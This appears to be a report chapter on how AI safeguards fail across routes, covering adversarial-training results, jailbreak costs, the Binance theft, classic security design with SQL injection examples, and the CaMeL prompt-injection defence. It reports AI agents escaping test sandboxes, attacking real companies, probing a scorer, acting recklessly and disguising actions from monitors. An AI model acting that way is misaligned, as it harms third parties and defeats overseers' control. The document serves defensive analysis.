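If refusals fail because their examples are too narrow, broader examples should help against attacks that the developer has not seen. Zheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with ReSI, an automated cycle of attack and repair. Each round has three stages:

1. Three automated tools attack the current model, and the system keeps every attack that works.
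2. The system tries several training methods on small samples of those attacks and picks up to two promising combinations.
3. It runs full training on these, adjusts them, and adopts the best result only if successful attacks have fallen and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless questions about as well as the original.

The last step checks directly for side effects, which ordinary patching often fails to do. GPT-4o helped choose what to try next. The four models went through one to three successful rounds before no further candidate passed.

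The researchers then used two attacks that had played no part in the training. H-CoT interferes with the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and X-Teaming is the adaptive conversation described earlier. The table gives the rate of successful attacks before and after training:

| Model | Standard requests | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.75% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% |
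| Ministral 3 14B | 53.5% → 3.0% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.25% → 2.0% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | 0.25% → 0.25% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% |

On average, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.4%. All four models became more resistant to it than any of the four leading commercial models in the study. This is strong evidence that safety training can teach a model to resist attacks it was not trained on.

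Results depended heavily on the training method. A3, an earlier automated method, reduced X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen only to 64.2%. Another, MAGIC, matched ReSI on Qwen at 17.0% but lowered the rate on DeepSeek only from 98.7% to 97.5%. A developer who tested either method on one model could easily have misjudged how well protection carries over.

ReSI's protection lowered Ministral's score on a test of graduate-level science from 71.2% to 66.2%. Safin answered fewer harmless but suspicious-looking questions (85.6%, down from 88.4%), but Qwen and DeepSeek answered more, so better protection does not have to make a model refuse more of them.

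ReSI's tests all used text, with no images, fine-tuning or tools. X-Teaming comes closest to a separate route because it needs a conversation, but its strategy was also new. The results therefore challenge the explanation for why safeguards are weak on new routes more than the claim that they are weak there. If broad training can prepare a model for unfamiliar strategies, it might also prepare it for unfamiliar routes, as Anthropic's more varied training did for agent tasks.

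### The effort needed to find a jailbreak

Success rates depend heavily on which attacks a tester tries, so UK AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on many harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. The experts needed ten minutes for the first system, because a publicly known method worked, and more than seven hours for the second, because they had to develop a new one.

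The testers still broke both systems, and by December 2025 they had broken every system they had tried. A comparison of two systems is also weak evidence about AI models in general, especially when it covers a subject that companies defend unusually well.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on these tests, reports that finding a universal jailbreak for one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The model and the route were the same in both cases. The difference came from where the company had focused its protection, so safeguards can miss a subject as well as a route.

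The institute also compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack. Differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). Developers therefore cannot rely on greater ability alone to make models resistant. Davies credits the progress to targeted work such as separate classifiers and extra training.

That work has been uneven. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated tools. To count, a jailbreak had to work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

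FAR.AI built its attacks by recombining known techniques, and every weakness it found belonged to a class that other developers already defended against. Grok and Gemini were therefore failing against old attacks through an old route, mainly because their developers had not adopted existing defences.

A model with a high price in this test can still be jailbroken. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that testers found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety document says that the UK institute found such jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the model's launch, some within hours.

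The institute's testers often have advantages that criminals lack. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some of the protections, and access to its monitoring models' reasoning, and let them switch off parts of the system. Work that takes experts seven hours under such conditions could take an outsider much longer, but once someone publishes a method, everyone else can use it in minutes.

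Companies also still patch individual jailbreaks. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon researchers found one, and the US government imposed export controls that led to a temporary shutdown of the model. CybersecAsia reports that Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier that blocked that method more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to the one method, and a similar attack could succeed more often.

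OpenAI reported broader progress in September 2026, saying that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing to check that earlier fixes still work, which is how a developer would detect a decline like the one Franco measured between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

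## Tests, internal use and company tools as unguarded routes

AI companies often run their models with fewer safeguards in hacking tests, training and their own staff's work than in their public products. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

A developer has a good reason to remove some safeguards for a hacking test. It needs to measure how well the model can attack computers before deciding how to protect the released version, and a classifier that blocked every attempt would prevent that. With those safeguards removed, safety depends on how well the developer isolates the test.

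### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models in the July tests ran without several safeguards that its customers' models have:

- classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests
- standing instructions that steer the model away from harmful actions
- "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen

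Nobody was monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests either, although OpenAI already monitored it in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. The need for an accurate measurement explains why the classifiers were missing but not why the monitoring was, since monitoring can run alongside a test without changing the score.

OpenAI relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. But all the agents could reach a shared service that supplied ordinary software, and that service was connected to the internet.

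Agents began leaving one another notes on the service in May, and some used it to get onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the people who later handled the incident did not understand its significance. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents. The staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

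The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI blocked the known flaws and withdrew a password the agents shared. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different way to leave notes and another flaw that let them reach the internet.

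The early July repair closed only the paths that agents had already used. Agents could still reach a shared service with an internet connection, so one new flaw was enough to defeat the isolation again.

About 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

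OpenAI later measured the likely effect of the missing safeguards. In a new test, the instructions and software from its public products made the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

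OpenAI produced these results itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve some of its monitoring. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse. METR's inquiry did not cover OpenAI's repairs.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity, and found nothing else as serious.

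All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. An older model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

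In its September assessment, Anthropic tested whether existing safeguards would have stopped the first three incidents. It tried its hacking classifiers, an "auto mode" that checks each action before an agent takes it, and a monitor that reviews records afterwards:

| Model in the incident | Hacking classifiers | Actions auto mode would have denied | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
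| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | 55% | Would have caught it |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | 7% | Would have caught it |

The classifiers' perfect record is less useful than it looks because they would likely have stopped a properly isolated test as well. They reacted almost immediately, probably because the test's instructions described an attack. A hacking test needs a safeguard that allows attacks on the practice target and blocks all others. Classifiers designed to keep the public from hacking at all do not make that distinction.

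Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The firm called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

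### Configuration errors and reckless models

In its July account, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's behaviour. The security company Sophos published a similar view in McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, which argued that the OpenAI case was mainly about containment and that long-established security principles still decide the outcome. If these were ordinary mistakes, they may reveal little about how AI companies build up safeguards.

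The Anthropic and Meta cases give this reading some support. All five incidents came from the same kind of error at the same contractor, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to five independent ones. Anthropic also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

However, a configuration error cannot explain every case. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

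The models' behaviour also mattered. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgment and concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

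A training choice may be part of the cause. Anthropic had prepared exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake.

Open connections and reckless models explain how the incidents began, but not why they could continue for so long. Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. With several layers, one mistake by a contractor would have done less damage.

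The missing layers reflect how the companies had added safeguards. In April, Anthropic began a major effort to strengthen its security and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later concluded that this effort had not covered tests, "third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI had likewise concentrated its monitoring on staff who used coding agents and paid less attention to research. Anthropic was responding to a forecast, so planning ahead can leave the same kind of gap as reacting to abuse.

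These incidents are good evidence that protection can be much weaker on one route than on another, but they do little to support the claim that safeguards fail when extended to a new route. Anthropic had run hacking tests since February 2025, so the route was not new, although it became more dangerous as models improved. The companies had also switched off some safeguards on purpose, which differs from a safeguard that stays on but works less well, as when a model refuses a request in chat but carries it out as an agent.

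### How many routes each response covers

The companies' later measures were broader than OpenAI's repair in early July:

| Response | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's repair, 5–6 July | Known flaws in one service | Other flaws in that service |
| OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning | Reinforcement learning and tests in which models use tools | Models less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol |
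| OpenAI's two layers of network isolation | High-risk research work, whichever flaw an agent finds | Lower-risk work, which has looser limits |
| Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts | Its own tests and, in a modified form, riskier training | Tests on partners' own systems |
| Anthropic's rules for partners | Hacking tests by outside organisations | Partners' other uses of Mythos 5 |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and receives a reward for success. OpenAI's agents had first misused the shared service during this kind of training, so extending monitoring to such training closes a gap that tests alone would not reveal. The rule applies whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools in training or testing, including tools that nobody has yet abused. For models in the Astra class, it covers every use of tools.

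A monitor that covers many routes can fail in the same way on all of them. When Anthropic's review monitor checked the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the systems as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

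Monitoring also needs people who will act on alerts. In June, OpenAI received one and let the test continue. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The two layers of network isolation come closest to fixing the whole class of flaws, because they don't depend on predicting which one an agent will find. OpenAI has removed the shared service from the research environment where the agents used it, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing other supporting services. An agent that takes over one of them should still face a separate barrier before reaching the internet, though the barriers themselves could have flaws.

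Anthropic's rules for partners address the route its April effort missed. Partners should block internet access by default, check the isolation before every test and confirm that the task is possible. They should also state which systems the model may attack and monitor it as it works. These rules would apply to a new contractor as well as to Irregular, but they depend on each partner following them. When Anthropic published them in August, it was still preparing similar guidance for partners who use Mythos 5 for other work, also without hacking safeguards.

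Employees' everyday use of models is another route. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding new tests, further training and monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Such monitoring could catch failures that differ from the first ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued that this kind of trial use is valuable if it reveals the underlying problem, but dangerous if a company only patches each new symptom.

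The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to look for underlying problems across the industry by logging such incidents systematically and investigating the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

In a letter about the Meta incident, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The standards would apply even to companies that have not yet had an incident, but they would cover only tests of the most advanced models.

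### The Binance theft

In October 2026, North Korean hackers got in through a company's own AI tool and stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Binance's investigation. In June, an employee trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September, they lured another engineer into a fake job interview and gave them an "assignment" containing harmful code. In October, they used that engineer's computer to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools.

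In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that Binance's AI tool helped the hackers reach two more engineers' computers. He thinks the only new part of the attack was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. The other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reuse of stolen passwords, did not require AI. Fake recruiters are an old trick, but Binance described the deception as more advanced than any it had seen before, so the fake interview may also have been partly new.

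An internal AI tool is an access route even if the public cannot use it. Safeguards that screen outsiders may not help against a command from an employee's computer, which a company normally trusts. Telephone exchanges on SS7 similarly trusted insiders.

But the theft is weak evidence that AI tools are less well protected than other internal software. Segal also blamed an overly broad permission to deploy software, and hackers who controlled one engineer's computer might have reached the other computers without AI.

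Binance's response in June protected one employee's computer and passwords, and the hackers moved on to a colleague. Segal recommends that engineers run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, which would protect against any fake assignment. He also wants companies to promise not to punish employees who report falling for one, since they would be admitting that they were looking for another job. Neither measure would limit what an internal AI tool could do for an intruder who got in some other way.

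## Design practices that closed many routes at once

Some attacks on ordinary software kept returning for decades because developers fixed the underlying flaws one at a time. In several cases, engineers eventually changed the design that made the attacks possible. The best-documented changes were separating commands from data, denying access unless a rule allowed it, replacing error-prone programming languages and turning off risky features.

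### Keeping a user's text out of the command

Programs usually send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose that a shop's website lets customers see their balance by typing their name. When Tom types "tom", the program inserts that text into a command:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'tom'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives an example of what an attacker could type instead: `tom' or '1'='1`. The program then builds this command:

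`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition, and the database returns every customer's balance. This attack, called SQL injection, works for much the same reason as a blue box did, because the user's content travels in the same stream as the controls.

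Deleting quotation marks from whatever customers type would be an incomplete patch. Where the program expects a number, an attacker can type `7 or 1=1`, which contains no quotation marks. The patch would also turn O'Brien into OBrien. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software companies from the US government agencies CISA and the FBI, describes this kind of cleaning as brittle and often possible to bypass.

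A parameterised query removes the weakness itself. The program first sends a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`

The program sends the customer's text separately from the query, and the database uses that text only to fill the gap in the query. The database therefore looks for a customer whose entire name is `tom' or '1'='1`, finds nobody and returns nothing. The database does not have to detect an attack, and cleverer text would fail in the same way.

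Parameterised queries work only if programmers use them, and *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google made them hard to avoid. Google's database tools accept only commands assembled from text in the program's own source code. If a programmer tries to add a customer's text to a command, the program will not build. The error message should point to the safe method. Anyone who needs the old method has to ask a team of experts to review the code and add it to a list of exceptions.

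Hundreds of applications use these tools, and according to Kern, who works at Google, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in any of them for more than a decade. Google used a similar design against cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays text from an attacker and the visitor's browser runs it as code. Hundreds of web applications built this way have together averaged less than one reported flaw a year. These figures leave out undiscovered flaws, but attackers and researchers have had a long time to look for them.

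Parameterised queries leave some gaps. A program cannot supply a table name or sort order as a separate value, so OWASP recommends choosing these from a fixed list. A determined programmer could also defeat Google's check by rebuilding a customer's text from individual letters in the source code. Kern says this has not been a significant problem, because the method is meant to prevent honest mistakes and trusted programmers are very unlikely to write such code.

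SQL injection is still common outside companies with rules like Google's. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered a form of parameterised query since 2004, but in 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through a file-transfer program made by the company Progress. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. Progress issued patches for three critical flaws in about two weeks. SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier.

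### Checking every request and refusing by default

A parameterised query does not check who is asking. If Tom types "anna", he will get Anna's balance unless another part of the system stops him.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, is that a system should check every access to every object. This includes access during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from a fault, when the usual controls may not be running. A system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check must update that result when someone loses permission.

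They illustrated the idea with a piece of hardware between the processor and the memory. It holds two numbers, a starting address and the number of further addresses that the current program may use. If these are 5,000 and 1,000, the program can reach addresses 5,000 to 6,000, and the hardware refuses requests for any other address, whatever the reason. The protection would be worthless if any program could change the two numbers, so only a trusted supervisor program can change them.

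Another principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder say E. Glaser suggested in 1965, is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Suppose a company creates a confidential file and forgets to update its access list. If the list names forbidden files, everybody can open the new file, and probably nobody will notice. If the list names permitted files, nobody can open the new file, and the first employee who needs it will complain, which reveals the mistake.

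A new access route is like the forgotten file. A system that blocks only listed actions leaves the route open until someone closes it, which may not happen until after the first abuse. If the system instead allows only listed actions, the route stays shut until someone opens it, and the operator can decide at that point what safeguards it needs. Refusal by default is therefore the practice described here that most directly addresses the claim about new routes.

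Refusal by default also blocks legitimate work, and people may respond by granting far too much access. OWASP gives the example of stored procedures, which are commands that programmers write in advance and keep inside the database. Properly written, they prevent SQL injection as well as parameterised queries do. But running them on Microsoft's database required a special permission, and the owner's was the only usual role that included it. Some companies therefore ran their websites with the owner's full rights, so an intruder who broke into the web server could do anything to the database, where previously they might only have been able to read it.

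Saltzer and Schroeder gave no measurements, and recent figures mostly show how often developers ignore their advice. In MITRE's 2025 ranking, missing permission checks rose from ninth place to fourth. CPO Magazine reports that broken access control, a category that includes failing to deny access by default, has topped OWASP's list of risks for many years. These rankings do not show how well the practice works when developers follow it. Google's record with SQL injection is better evidence, because its tools block programmers' direct database commands unless the experts have made an exception.

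### Languages that rule out memory errors

Many of the most serious software flaws occur when a program uses the wrong part of the computer's memory. In the language C, a list of numbers does not store its length, so the programmer has to make sure the program never reads or writes past the end.

Kern shows how a careful programmer can still fail. His example adds two numbers to find a position in the list. It checks that neither the numbers nor their sum is negative, and that the sum is below 42. But if one number is 2,147,483,647, the largest a typical C integer can hold, adding 2 usually makes the sum wrap round to a negative number.

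The check for a negative sum can miss this because the C standard lets the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, assume that such an overflow never happens. A widely used compiler therefore deletes the check as unnecessary, and the program reads memory far outside the list.

In Rust, a list stores its length, and the program checks every requested position against that length. A request outside the list causes an error instead of reaching other memory. The Rust compiler also rejects ordinary code that could use a piece of memory after the program has released it. An attacker may still crash a Rust program, but a crash usually does much less damage than an attacker taking control.

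Google began prioritizing memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Serious memory flaws in Android fell from 223 that year to 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, a security company's blog. Google announced in 2024 that the count had dropped below 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Memory flaws made up 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory flaws fell along with their share, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

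Most of Android's existing code was still in C and C++ during this period. Improving only the new code can work because people keep finding and repairing the old flaws. As an invented example, suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and each year developers repair a fifth of them while new code adds 200 more. The total stays at 1,000. If new code stops adding flaws, $1000 \times 0.8^5 \approx 328$ are left after five years, without anyone rewriting the old code.

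Google has reduced new flaws in Android but not eliminated them. In the first three quarters of 2025, its programmers added almost as much C++ as Rust, after subtracting deleted lines.

Vander Stoep also compared memory flaws per line of code. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one known memory flaw, which Google found before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust code is newer and some flaws take years to find. Still, if the Rust code contained ten more undiscovered flaws, the rate would be 2.2 per million, about 450 times lower than for C and C++.

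The one known flaw was in "unsafe" Rust code, which permits some operations that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe, because an operating system has to work directly with hardware and older code. A separate safeguard, which surrounds some blocks of memory with areas that no program may use, would have stopped anyone from exploiting the flaw. Google was still working with phone makers to make that safeguard compulsory.

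Rust did not slow Google's programmers down. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Programmers chose which work to do in each language, so the differences may partly reflect the kind of work. But the figures suggest that a fix for a whole class of bugs does not always cause the loss of performance that makes many protections unpopular.

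Memory-safe languages do nothing about SQL injection or a missing permission check, since a program can make either mistake without touching the wrong memory.

### Switching off AutoRun

Removing a feature can protect a system without any new safeguard. AutoRun, a Windows feature, started a program from a USB drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in. According to The Register (2011), malicious software had used it to spread for more than a decade. Virus scanners could look for each malicious program, but the next one could spread in the same way.

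In Windows 7, Microsoft stopped AutoRun from starting programs on USB drives. It offered the same change for the older XP and Vista in August 2009, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft pushes anti-AutoRun update at XP, Vista users*, but users had to change the settings themselves or find the fix on Microsoft's website. In February 2011, Microsoft began sending it out as an automatic update.

Infections fell quickly. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May, its removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. Other things may have changed at the same time, and Microsoft gave no figures for similar computers without the update. But the optional fix had been available throughout 2010, so the fall reflects what happened when Microsoft stopped relying on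 users to install it.

The update applied to USB drives and similar devices, but not to CDs and DVDs. Graham Cluley's *USB Autorun malware on the wane* points out that some of the malicious software could also spread in other ways. The update closed one route very effectively, regardless of which program tried to use it.

### What the successful changes had in common

Telephone, card and email fraud provide three more examples. Bell moved the signals that controlled its trunk lines to a separate channel that callers could not reach. Chip cards produced a one-time code for each payment, so a recording of one payment could not be used to make another. Complaints to the few banks that processed spammers' card sales interrupted a service that those sellers could not easily replace.

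The changes that reduced abuse most reliably tended to meet four conditions:

- The control does not need to recognise the attack.
- It lies where every route must pass.
- It is on by default.
- The old, unprotected route is shut.

Anyone can find common features in a handful of successes, so cases in which a fix worked poorly, or only in some places, are a better test:

| Change | Works without recognising attacks | Covers every route | On by default | Old route shut |
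|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised queries at Google | Yes | Yes, in applications that use its tools | Yes | Yes, apart from reviewed exceptions |
| Parameterised queries elsewhere | Yes | Only where programmers use them | Often not | Often not |
| AutoRun fix, 2009 | Yes | USB drives only | No | No |
| AutoRun fix, 2011 | Yes | USB drives only | Yes | Yes, for USB drives |
| American chip cards | Yes | Shops, but not websites | Yes | No, because the stripe still worked |
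| Complaints to spammers' banks | No | Card sales only | No | Only until the seller found another bank |
| Rust in Android | Yes | New Rust code only | Increasingly | No |

The two AutoRun rows describe the same technical change, but only the automatic version was followed by the large fall in infections. Similarly, parameterised queries are the same technique everywhere, but Google made them the default and blocked the alternative. SQL injection nearly disappeared there, while it stayed near the top of MITRE's list. Google also has more security experts than most companies, so its rules may not explain the whole difference.

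Abuse also continued where other conditions were not met. Chip cards did not protect payments made on websites or with the old magnetic stripe. Complaints to banks worked only if someone recognised a forbidden sale, so pharmacies could avoid them by disguising their sales.

Android is an exception to the fourth condition, because its memory flaws fell sharply while most of the old code remained in use. But that result measures flaws, not successful attacks, and an attacker may need only one flaw. Vander Stoep replies that attackers can chain several memory flaws together to get past other defences, so reducing flaws strengthens those defences too. Suppose a break-in requires three separate flaws, and an attacker's chance of finding each one falls from 50% to 10%. If the three searches are independent, the chance of finding all three falls from 12.5% to 0.1%. For an attack that needs only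 one flaw, the chance falls only from 50% to 10%, so the old code still matters a great deal.

### Where the trust goes

Even a fix that meets all four conditions depends on trusting someone or something. Because Google uses parameterised queries, it no longer has to trust thousands of programmers to write every database command correctly, but it does have to trust the experts who maintain the tools and approve exceptions. Rust moves the trust to the compiler and the small part of the code marked unsafe.

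This is an improvement if the new place is smaller and easier to inspect. Kern argues that most flaws came from ordinary programmers making subtle mistakes with risky operations, not from errors in well-reviewed tools. A few experts can examine a few tools more closely than anyone can check every line of a huge program.

The benefit can disappear if the trusted group grows, as it did when telephone companies let many more firms onto the signalling network SS7 without adding a check on their messages. The conditions need rechecking whenever someone new gets access to the protected side.

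A single control for every route also creates a risk. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the machinery that all users share, because a mistake in it can harm everybody. This conflicts with the advice to put a control where every route must pass. Their first principle, to keep a design as small and simple as possible, reduces the conflict because people can inspect a small shared control line by line. However, any flaw they miss will still affect every route.

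### Why some fixes took decades

None of these practices prevented the first abuse, and a fix for a whole class of problems can come as late as a patch for one. Microsoft changed AutoRun after more than ten years of malicious software, and Google turned to Rust when memory flaws already made up most of Android's vulnerabilities.

How quickly a fix spread depended largely on how many people had to act and what they had to replace. Microsoft could send its AutoRun update directly to customers' computers, and results showed within three months. Bell's fix took decades because it required new exchanges, and American card networks had to persuade shops to buy new terminals.

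Parameterised queries required no new equipment, but no single company could make everyone who writes software for a database use them. Twenty years after MySQL added them, CISA and the FBI could only urge executives to review their companies' code and make parameterised queries the default.

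## The same practices applied to AI systems

A parameterised query protects a database because the program sets the command before it receives the customer's text. An AI agent can get similar protection by planning its work before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system that does this, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

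### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL combines two language models with an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

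1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes the complete plan as a short program.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the notes.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, picks out the address and the document's name. The interpreter stores them as variables without showing them to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels every variable. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a label records where the value came from and who may read it.
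5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a set of rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = read(notes, "Bob's address")
title = read(notes, "document Bob wants")
send_email(to=address, attach=fetch(title))
```

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes instructing the agent to email the company's payroll to a stranger. The reading model might try to follow it, but it cannot send email, and the program contains no step that would send the payroll, so rewording the instruction would not help.

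A subtler attacker could replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker. Willison's earlier two-model design, proposed in 2023, had this flaw. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the notes rather than from a source the user trusts, so a rule can require the user's approval before the email is sent.

Somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date. Users who get too many approval requests may also start to approve everything.

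### The tasks CaMeL leaves unfinished

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services, with attacks planted in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL originally completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later tests by other researchers were much less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, while the rival completed 59.

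Some of CaMeL's security in such tests comes from the agent doing very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL, running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, stopped the attack but also failed the user's task. In 84% of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls before it stopped, usually just to look something up.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's rule checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without those checks, an attacker still cannot add a step to the plan but can change the address in an existing one. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for a typical task, CaMeL processes about 2.8 times as much input and produces about 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent.

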